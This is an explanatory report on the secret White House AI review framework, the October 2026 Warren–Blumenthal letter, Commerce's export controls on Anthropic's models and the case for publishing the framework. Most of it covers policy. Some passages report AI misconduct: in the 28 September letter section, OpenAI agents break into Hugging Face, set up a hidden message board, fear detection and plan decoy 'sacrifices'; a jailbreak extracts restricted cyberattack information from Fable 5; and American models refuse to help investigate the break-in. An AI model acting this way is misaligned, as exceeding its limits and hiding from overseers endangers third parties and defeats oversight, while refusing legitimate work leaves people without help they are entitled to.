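# Senate Democrats' October 2026 demand for the White House's unpublished AI review framework

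## The executive order and the unpublished review framework

The review framework is a seven-page United States government document on how federal agencies examine the most advanced artificial intelligence models before companies release them. President Donald Trump's administration finished it around 1 August 2026, presented it to selected companies on 4 August and declined to publish it. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October two Democratic senators wrote to administration officials asking how the AI industry had influenced the framework. The review framework is separate from the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a public set of recommendations to Congress that the White House released on 20 March 2026. *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026)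 describes those recommendations.

### Why governments test models before release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Pre-release testing means examining such a model's capabilities and risks before its developer offers it to the public or to wider groups of customers. Timing matters most in cybersecurity, because a model that finds software flaws can help an intruder break into a hospital's systems as well as help the hospital's technicians fix the flaws. If the government and a few chosen defenders get the model some weeks early, they can make repairs before attackers have the same tool.

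Much of the concern in Washington began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic previewed in April 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it could find highly complex software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them, and Anthropic said it had found thousands. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. According to the accounting firm EY, the government's side of these voluntary agreements was handled by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office inside Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some pre-release testing was therefore under way a month before Trump signed anything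 on the subject.

### The June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, in private and without notice, Semafor reported, after the administration had shelved an earlier draft. Much of the official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of government computer systems. Trump also told the Treasury to form a voluntary clearinghouse in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The provisions on frontier models are in section 3, which is barely a page long.

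Section 3 applies to a "covered frontier model", a label that depends only on a model's advanced cyber capabilities. Trump directed the agencies to build a classified benchmarking process, which uses standard tests to measure these capabilities, and to set the threshold above which a model is covered. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model meets the definition. A model's ability to help with biological weapons, for example, is not part of the definition.

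The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". A developer can use it to ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against hackers and disloyal insiders. The developer and the government then jointly choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early, to help strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

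Under the order's text, the 30 days run up to the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", though press accounts often describe them as a window before public release. General release comes later, and Trump set no interval for it. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a three-day review would satisfy the text.

Trump specified that none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, a developer can therefore decline to take part, and section 3 gives reviewers no power to stop a release if they dislike what they find.

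The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) lead the work. They must consult the president's science adviser, the Commerce Department (through its standards institute) and the White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director). The national cyber director's office, ONCD, therefore has only a consulting role, but nearly every reported step in the framework's history involves it. ONCD briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other companies on the planned order on 19 May, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which relayed a report in the Information. It later sent the draft framework to companies and collected their customer lists.

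The order does not name CAISI, the office with the most direct experience of testing. By November the office had been renamed (its initials are now CAISSI), had a budget of about $10 million a year, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report that N+ published in Spanish as *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*.

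The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. Trump did not require them to publish it, and he did not classify it. In the order, "classified" describes the benchmarking process, not the framework. Trump also instructed the agencies to design the framework with AI developers, which is relevant to the senators' inquiry because it means some company involvement was intended. How much the companies changed the framework is still unknown.

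### From draft to briefing

The government did not wait for the framework before reviewing models. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists three cases. In June the government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which in effect took them off the market, then worked with the company on their security before they returned. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave it early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The restriction on Anthropic's models applied to any foreign national, inside the United States or abroad, according to a MeriTalk article about a 3 August letter in which five other Democratic senators asked for a clearer process. Companies deciding that summer whether to join a voluntary scheme had just seen the government use a compulsory tool on a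 competitor.

*White House moves toward voluntary AI model review framework* (2026), in Data Privacy and Security Insider, relays reporting that ONCD meanwhile circulated a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the three companies jointly submitted edits. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) also says the three companies gave feedback on a draft. But on the morning of the August briefing, people familiar with the plans told Semafor that the three companies and Meta had yet to see details of the framework. Both accounts could be true if the companies had read a draft and were waiting for the final version.

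On Monday 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the deadline and that talks with industry about next steps were under way. The official added that the administration was not obliged to "broadcast" a document to the world just because it wasn't marked classified. This was the closest the White House came that week to a public explanation.

Staff-level meetings with companies followed on Tuesday 4 August. According to Forlini's sources, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, a Daily Signal article, that Google also attended. Officials told the companies that they would not release the framework publicly. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) first reported this, citing three sources. People familiar with the meeting confirmed it to Semafor,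 adding that officials had promised a public event later in the month to promote the framework. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons.

Even the companies in the room left without a copy of the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that officials did not let them scan or photograph it, so those who are supposed to follow it have been working largely from memory.

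### What is known about the contents

An earlier Axios report, *Scoop* (2026), gives the fullest account of the text. It was published on the day of the briefing and relies on several unnamed people briefed on the meetings. The later September Axios report adds some details, as does an index of withheld records that ONCD produced in a lawsuit on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index. Bot Mutiny is a small site, but the index is a government document and the plaintiff has posted it. In the table, "official" marks what the government has put in writing or an official has told the press on the record, "reported" marks what comes only from unnamed sources, and "unknown" marks what neither has supplied.

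| Point | What is known | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Title, length and date | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", seven pages, 31 July 2026 | Official (Bot Mutiny, from ONCD's index) |
| Participation | Voluntary | Official (Federal Register) |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Official, from the June order (Federal Register) |
| Models covered | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Reported (Axios) |
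| Meaning of "state of the art" and "national security risk" | No clear definition in the text | Reported (Axios) |
| Open-weight models | Outside the framework, with a clause against reading it as a restriction on them after release | Reported (Axios) |
| Security during review | High-security storage, limits on employees' access, detailed access logs | Reported (Axios) |
| Reviewers | Officials from several offices; which ones is unknown | Reported (Axios) |
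| Incidents before release | No process for companies to report them publicly | Reported (Axios) |
| Trusted partners | ONCD's index confirms that they exist; their names are unknown | Official in part (Bot Mutiny) |
| Foreign governments as trusted partners | No answer | Unknown |
| Companies taking part | No official list | Unknown |
| Cyber threshold for coverage | Part of the classified benchmarking work | Unknown |
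| What follows if reviewers find a serious danger | No account | Unknown |

The framework's treatment of open-weight models is the best supported of the reported details. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run. Mitchell's and Axios' sources both said that the framework excludes these models. Bloomberg reported that officials told American companies that Chinese open-weight models were excluded, according to The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, argues that a scheme built on voluntary cooperation was never the right tool for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. The exemption may not last, since Mitchell reported that officials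 said at the briefing they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

The reported definition of a covered model is harder to assess because it is less precise than the order's. The order bases coverage on a measured level of cyber capability, whereas the framework, if the accounts are right, covers models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security, and does not clearly define the last two criteria. One source described the result to Axios as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model: "you know what I mean". The classified threshold may be more precise, but a developer would still have to ask the government whether its model is covered, and Axios' sources said in September that how to do so was one of the unanswered questions.

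Some of what companies learned on 4 August came from officials' remarks and may not be in the document. For example, officials encouraged them to submit models close to their release versions rather than early ones. Two people familiar with the meeting told The Daily Signal that some in the industry felt they had received little guidance, while others attributed this to a framework that would change with the technology. In September a White House official told Axios that work with industry on implementation was continuing. The seven-page document may therefore be a poor guide to how reviews run in practice.

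### The position in December 2026

The framework was still unpublished when CBS News covered it on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The most direct attempt to obtain the text has been a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask federal agencies for records, subject to exemptions. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that the group sued ONCD, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House science office on 1 September. Two weeks later, the group narrowed its request to the text, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority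 for the scheme and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse.

ONCD answered for all the defendants on 30 October. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal, which came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. ONCD justified withholding the framework by citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privileges that protect internal deliberation and legal advice. The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because FOIA's national security exemption covers only properly classified material. Officials may have classified some or all of the document, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Bot Mutiny's summary does not make clear which.

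Twenty-eight of the records in the index are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. ONCD says it derived those names from confidential customer lists it had received. The earliest message dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was complete, so officials were clearing customers while the rules were still in draft. ONCD identified one record on legal authority, a draft executive order of 24 May that includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

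As of early December 2026, the administration has not released any of the framework's text, and no leaked copy has surfaced. Review remains voluntary. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The bill has been referred to committee but has not advanced further. Administration officials met AI companies on 3 December to discuss the separate September accord, a set of voluntary commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the accord's next deadlines as 31 December and 31 January.

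## What Warren and Blumenthal asked

Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut sent their letter on Monday 5 October 2026. Gold broke the story in Semafor before dawn the next day and linked to the letter. 李 (Li) gave the fullest account of the requests in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, published in Chinese on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Li named two recipients, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter also went to other senior officials, whom Li does not name. The senators wanted answers by 19 October.

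In a 6 October news release from Warren's office, carried by Targeted News Service, the senators accuse the administration of "accommodating the interests of Big Tech CEOs" when it should be addressing the safety and security risks of increasingly sophisticated AI systems. Outsiders can rarely establish such a motive without internal records, and much of the letter requests those records.

The senators based the charge on press reports about how the June order changed during drafting. By their account, ONCD's May draft provided for a mandatory 60-day government assessment of frontier models, then 75 days of testing with a limited set of users, and let the government block a model whose risks it found unacceptable. After executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, officials made the scheme voluntary and narrowed its coverage. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk then reportedly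 raised concerns with Trump, and the signed order shortened a 90-day testing window to 30 days. Most of the senators' requests concern whether the companies caused these changes, which is disputed.

### How the June order took shape

The senators asked for records of in-person meetings between technology companies and officials about the June order, and for the communications between them. Few of these contacts have a public date, though ONCD's 19 May briefing does. A full list would let anyone compare the dates of the contacts with the dates of changes to the text. Evidence that officials dropped the mandatory review before the companies complained would weaken the senators' account. The reverse order would support their account but not prove it, because Trump had his own reason. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, he called off an earlier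 signing because he did not want the federal government to slow innovation.

Even a complete answer from Bessent and Lutnick might miss the most important conversations. If Zuckerberg and Musk spoke to Trump directly, the Treasury and Commerce departments may have no record of what they said. Li describes the request as covering contacts about the order, which Trump signed on 2 June. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sent in their edits to the review framework in late July. An official who wanted to answer narrowly could leave out those edits by treating the framework as a separate matter, although the agencies wrote it under the order.

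The request for successive drafts of the order would probably settle the most questions. The versions the senators describe don't fully match, because the May draft's two periods total 135 days if they run one after the other, but the later cut started from 90. Either there was an intermediate draft or the figures in the press reports measured different things. At least one draft certainly exists, since ONCD's index lists a version dated 24 May.

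The drafts would also test Bessent's public position. On 3 June, the day after Trump signed the order, he told Senator Mark Warner at a Senate Finance Committee hearing that it "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety". FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that he also disputed that the administration had scaled the order back from previous drafts. If the May draft was mandatory and gave the government power to block a release, his position is hard to defend. If the press reports misdescribed the draft, Bessent could easily show this by releasing it. The drafts alone would not explain why the text changed, though, unless they included margin comments.

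ONCD also reportedly sent the industry a 31-item questionnaire, and the senators asked for both the questions and the companies' replies. A written reply is better evidence of what a company wanted than an official's meeting notes, and it could be compared with what the company was telling the public. The questions would show which parts of the policy officials still considered open.

It is less certain that the questionnaire covered the length or force of government reviews. After Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in the spring, ONCD sent technology companies a list of questions about the software flaws that such models were likely to uncover. It asked how to decide which flaws to fix first and how to get fixes to operators of critical infrastructure without tipping off attackers. If that list was the questionnaire, the replies may be mostly about patching, which would make them more relevant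 to the security side of the order than to the senators' charge.

The senators then asked whom else the administration had consulted, naming independent evaluators (organisations that test AI models without belonging to a developer), consumer groups, operators of critical infrastructure and academic experts. The June order required the agencies to hear only from developers and certain officials, so they would not have breached it by consulting nobody else. But the companies subject to review would then have been the only outsiders consulted. A White House official told Politico in the summer that the administration was talking to "many more" organisations than the three large laboratories, but according to Fortune's account, the official was referring to industry partners.

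The administration can point to some contact with infrastructure operators. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of systemically important banks in April to discuss the risks of Mythos. Banks run critical infrastructure by any definition. But discussing the risks with them is different from consulting them on the rules, and a useful answer to the senators would distinguish between the two.

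### What the tests measure and what happens when a model fails

According to Li, the senators also asked officials to disclose what the framework contains and how the testing works, including which capabilities and risks the government examines before a model is deployed, which benchmarks it uses, and what it does when a model fails.

In September, Gold (2026) had already reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right were urging the White House to release the text. The senators' questions go beyond the text, because the seven pages may not specify what testers do with a particular model. CBS News points out that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or even confirm that one took place. The public therefore relies on what companies volunteer. OpenAI's chief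 executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process had been "productive". That remark doesn't reveal what the reviewers measured or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

An answer about capabilities and risks would show whether reviewers keep to the order's cyber-only definition of a covered model. If they also test whether a model can help with biological weapons or tends to act against its instructions, the government is doing more than the order describes, and developers have agreed to more than the public knows. If they test only for hacking, a model could complete its review without being checked for other dangers, though most people would assume that "government-tested" covered more than hacking.

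Of all the questions, the one about benchmarks gives officials the best grounds for answering in private, because Trump ordered a classified benchmarking process. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the 3 August letter led by Kirsten Gillibrand, five other Democratic senators had already asked for an unclassified response with a classified annex if necessary. Bessent and Lutnick could likewise name the kinds of test in public and put the test items and thresholds in a classified annex.

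Who runs the tests also matters, and Lutnick is the natural person to ask because his department houses the testing office formerly known as CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A month after the senators wrote, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI is supposed to be an independent division of Commerce. If the arrangement continues, a reply from Lutnick alone might not cover who sees the test results or who acts on them.

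The largest gap in the public record is what happens after a model fails a test. As the senators describe it, the May draft allowed the government to stop the deployment. Section 3 of the signed order specifies no consequence. Officials may rely on persuasion, ask for a delay, or hold in reserve the export controls that Commerce placed on Anthropic's models in June. If export controls are the real sanction, the scheme is less voluntary than it appears in the order, and a developer deciding whether to submit a model would want to know that. Gillibrand and her colleagues raised the same point in August when they asked which legal authorities the administration meant to use to restrict a model. If there is no sanction, a developer can receive a bad result and still release the model without the public knowing.

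Even if Protect Democracy wins in court, most of the senators' questions would remain unanswered, because the group's narrowed request does not cover the questionnaire, the meeting records or the consequences of a failed test.

### The letter of 28 September

Li reports that the two senators had written to the Treasury a week earlier, on 28 September, asking it to explain the government's secret, voluntary testing of advanced models. They also asked why the government had not yet announced a federal investigation of the companies involved after a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

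OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. Blumenthal took this up with the company first, in a letter of 9 September (Blumenthal, 2026). He asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents might have used other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed those incidents. He also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee heard of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. In passages that Capitol Releases reproduces, he described agents that set up their own message board, worried about being caught and planned to "sacrifice" some agents as decoys. He wrote that the operation "could be considered a federal crime".

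That phrase helps to explain the September letter to the Treasury. If the break-in may have been a crime, a senator can reasonably ask whether anyone is investigating it. If a leading developer lost control of models during its own tests, the quality of the government's tests matters more than it did in June. The Treasury was a sensible place to send questions about testing because it was one of the framework's lead agencies, but it was a less obvious place to ask about a criminal investigation, which the Justice Department would normally handle.

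The next day Trump and company leaders signed the September accord. Asked whether it was binding, Trump said he thought it was "morally binding", and Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). The senators cited the accord in their October letter as further evidence for their charge. They pointed to reporting that Zuckerberg had played a central role in shaping it and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had helped win over other companies, and they argued that no such promise could replace binding regulation.

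Within a week, the inquiry grew from one department to several and came to cover who shaped the testing as well as how it works. It did not become bipartisan, and on the same Monday Republican Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to warn him against alarmism about AI.

### Why these two senators

Warren is the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of the Senate Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs Committee. The post gives her staff and a platform, but she cannot issue a subpoena (a legally binding demand for documents or testimony) alone.

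AI testing concerns Warren's banking committee partly because banks were among the first to worry about what Mythos could do. Mueller reports that financial institutions warned Bessent that advanced models could expose critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve systems they use to send money to each other. One of these systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Bessent then steered the administration away from a hands-off approach and helped shape the June order. He has called himself "one of the point people on our AI policy". Warren's committee questions him about banks, and he also helped write the policy she is asking about.

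Warren had written to Bessent on 3 June, the day after Trump signed the order, to ask what the Treasury had done to protect the financial sector from AI-enabled cyberattacks. She argued that the department's deregulation of Wall Street was leaving the system more vulnerable, Semafor reported. Five days later, Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee released her letter asking its chairman, Tim Scott, for a hearing with Bessent and Lutnick on what she called the administration's "failure to meaningfully oversee the industry" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The letter cited a Wired article about how Trump had finally come to sign the order, so she was already interested in how the policy came about four months before the October letter.

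The committee oversees Lutnick mainly through its jurisdiction over export controls, which his department administers. Members argued over these controls at the committee's AI hearing on 11 June, where Warren raised the danger of advanced chips ending up in China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). Commerce used the same kind of power on Anthropic's models that month, so the committee has a direct interest in whether export controls are now the penalty for refusing a voluntary review.

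Some of Warren's earlier letters were more about money and secrecy than safety. In November 2025 she asked two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, about possible plans to support OpenAI and other companies with public funds, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025). In July 2026 she wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and seven technology companies about contracts for AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. She complained that the department had supplied "virtually no details" and had not answered earlier congressional requests, according to MeriTalk's *Warren Seeks AI Contract Details From Pentagon, Tech Firms*. A sceptic could, with some justification, read the October letter as part of a long campaign against large technology companies, but that would not make its questions any easier to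 answer.

Blumenthal began this Congress in 2025 as the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a Senate panel with broad authority to examine how the government works. That makes him a fitting partner for an inquiry that crosses several departments, although he signed the September letter to OpenAI without a committee title. In June, he and Warren had also introduced a bill to make the Office of Financial Research, part of the Treasury, collect data on financial companies' exposure to AI, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026).

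### After the deadline

The deadline was 19 October, but no public reply or refusal had appeared by early December 2026. Officials may have answered privately, but senators usually publicise a useful or insulting answer. The Senate Banking Committee's *Minority Press Releases* page has no headline about a response in the weeks up to late November. Its only headline about an AI developer from those weeks concerns the effects of a stock market listing by Anthropic.

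The closest thing to an official answer was ONCD's refusal in the Protect Democracy case, which came eleven days after the senators' deadline and also covered the Treasury and Commerce. That refusal concerned a different request under a different law, and it does not bind the departments in dealing with Congress. Still, they would be unlikely to give two minority senators a document that they were refusing to give a court plaintiff.

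By November Warren had turned to Nvidia, after reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted Huang. She and Senator Chris Coons told Lutnick and two other officials to preserve records on that matter, a step that often comes before a formal demand. The two senators have announced nothing similar for the records behind the June order. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Lutnick is no longer on the witness list for a Banking Committee hearing set for 3 December, and that Senator Andy Kim wants both him and Bessent to testify there under oath about Nvidia. Democrats take control of the Senate on 3 January 2027, which will give them the power to subpoena.

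## The case for publishing the framework

Warren and Blumenthal's October letter was mostly about influence, but there are other reasons to publish the review framework. Even if every edit Google, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed was sensible, and officials accepted each one on its merits, customers would still not know what might take an American model off the market. Smaller developers would still have to guess at the terms of review, and the public could not check what officials do with their early access. Critics made these arguments before the letter, often citing what the government did to Anthropic in June.

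### The June export-control directive

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company needed a licence for any export or transfer of the models, including to its own foreign staff, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick signed the letter, which threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

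Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a method of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same.

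Officials gave a different account. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to supply restricted information about cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the matter with the administration. The White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gave another possible motive, though Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks.

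The restrictions lasted 18 days. Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. DW, citing a letter from Lutnick that Reuters had seen, reports that Anthropic had by then agreed to conditions that included detecting and addressing security risks.

### Predictability and Chinese models

On 3 August, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly used the directive as the main example in their letter to six senior officials, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns, but objected that nobody outside the government could tell what standard it had applied.

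Full answers to the senators' nine questions would amount to something close to a rulebook. The senators asked what makes a model risky enough to restrict, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. They asked whether an affected company gets notice, a chance to submit technical evidence and a way to appeal. They also asked about changes that officials request informally, perhaps with an export control as leverage, and how the government records those requests. They gave the administration 30 days to reply. None of the offices immediately responded to a reporter's questions about the letter, according to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*.

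The senators also argued that this uncertainty could push customers toward Chinese models. A bank or an allied government that cannot predict whether Washington will cut off a model has reason to keep it out of important work, or at least to have a substitute ready. Chinese open-weight models are an obvious substitute because they are cheap and because nobody can switch off a copy that a customer has downloaded and runs itself. If enough customers hedge in this way, American developers lose business to systems that may carry risks of censorship and espionage. This would also defeat one of the administration's own aims. Kerry (2026) notes in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the administration has focused on exporting American AI.

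Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports two reactions that are good evidence for the first part of this argument. Gartner, a technology research firm, told clients that no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using, and warned that it would probably happen again. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited Mythos and Fable as an example of the risks of relying too heavily on certain models. But wanting an alternative does not mean wanting a Chinese one. The European politicians whom Nolan quotes mostly called for AI under their own countries' control, and the European Union had launched its programme to reduce dependence on foreign technology before the directive.

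The senators cited two facts to link the directive to Chinese models. The first was that the share price of a Chinese lab they did not name roughly doubled after Anthropic's models went offline. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, and the senators did not show how much of the rise was related to Anthropic or that any customer had switched.

The senators also pointed out that Hugging Face had to investigate the July break-in with a Chinese model because American models refused to help. This was a real case of adoption, but it resulted from those refusals rather than a government cutoff. The senators tried to link the refusals to the government by suggesting that American labs were overcautious because they feared an opaque government process. They may be right about some refusals. But Anthropic acknowledged in its 12 June statement that many users already found Fable's safeguards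 too broad, so developers were building very cautious models before the directive.

Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers a simpler explanation. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), he says companies choose Chinese models mainly because they cost less and are easy to adapt. DoorDash, for example, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to Chinese models to save money. Bresnick thinks Trump's unpredictability makes the problem worse, but he also considers China unpredictable. He warned that Beijing may bar foreigners from its most advanced models, leaving customers with the versions they had already downloaded and no updates. On this evidence, the directive gave customers a good reason to want a backup, but it probably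 explains only a small part of the move to Chinese models.

It is also unclear how much publication would help. The framework did not exist on 12 June, and Commerce acted under export-control law, which the seven pages may not cover. The senators seem to have recognised this, because they asked for a public framework set out in statute as well as answers about the existing one.

Publication could still settle the narrower question of whether a model that has been through review can later be restricted. Anthropic spent the weeks before Fable's launch testing its safeguards with the US government and others, and the model was restricted anyway. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a reviewed model would want to know if the framework offers more assurance than that testing did.

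The administration may not have settled the standards itself. *What Should Be Done*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation on 26 June 2026, argued that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do before officials would accept the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. The August text reportedly lacks clear definitions, which suggests that this may still be true. If so, publishing the framework would give companies less guidance than they hope for, but Congress and customers would at least learn that the guidance does not exist.

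### How secrecy favours large companies

Stan (2026) makes the competition argument in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A company that has read the rules can schedule a launch around the review and set up the required security in advance, while other companies must work from press reports. Gold found that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its conversations.

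A hypothetical company of forty people has trained a closed model to find flaws in hospital software. A full 30-day review would delay the launch at a cost of $1.5 million. If the company skips the review and the government later forces the model off the market, it loses $10 million. If we assume for now that going through the review removes this risk entirely, the company should submit the model if it puts the chance of government action above 15%, because 15% of $10 million is $1.5 million.

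If the true chance is 2%, because the model falls well short of what worries officials, the expected loss from skipping the review is only $200,000, and a nervous company that submits anyway wastes $1.3 million. If the true chance is 40%, the expected loss from skipping is $4 million, and a company that launches without review is $2.5 million worse off than if it had submitted. The small company could easily make either mistake, while a competitor that knows the rules and the reviewers has a better idea of which case applies to it.

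Anthropic's experience makes the calculation even harder. If the review only halves the risk of later government action, the small company should submit only when it puts the original risk above 30%. It cannot make this calculation without some idea of how much a completed review would lower the risk, and nobody has told it. If it planned to release the model's weights, the reported exemption for open-weight models would mean it didn't have to make this decision, but its launch would then depend on the accuracy of what unnamed sources told reporters.

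The company could ask the government whether its model is covered, though it might not know how to ask, or it could stay out of the scheme. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted on the morning of the August briefing that companies left out of the briefing could face a complicated choice about joining. After the meeting, Semafor reported concern in the industry that these companies might not opt in because they knew too little. Secrecy could therefore reduce the number of models the government sees, which would defeat the purpose of the scheme.

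Publication would remove only part of the large companies' advantage. Most major developers already had agreements with Commerce to test their models before release, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the*, so they know the testers and the process. Reading the seven-page framework would not give a newcomer that experience. Some smaller companies reportedly attended the August briefing, and even the largest companies left without a copy of the framework.

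The number of small developers affected today is also probably low. According to Nolan, an official told Axios in June that no other model on the market had passed the capability level of Mythos. But more companies will reach that level over time, and a small developer far below it may still pay lawyers to find that out.

### Accountability and an unlikely coalition

On 9 September, 28 organisations sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, organised it. Signatories on the left included the Center for American Progress, Public Citizen and Demand Progress. Those on the right included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation.

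The coalition's main argument was about government power. The framework gives officials the first look at very powerful technology and a say in who else may use it early. The groups argued that the public is entitled to know the standards and structure of this process, and that members of Congress need to see the framework while they write AI laws. The coalition accepted that security or confidentiality might justify withholding some portions. Rocco went further in the press release, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework*, calling the framework the only federal check on models before deployment. That is an exaggeration, because Commerce has separate testing agreements.

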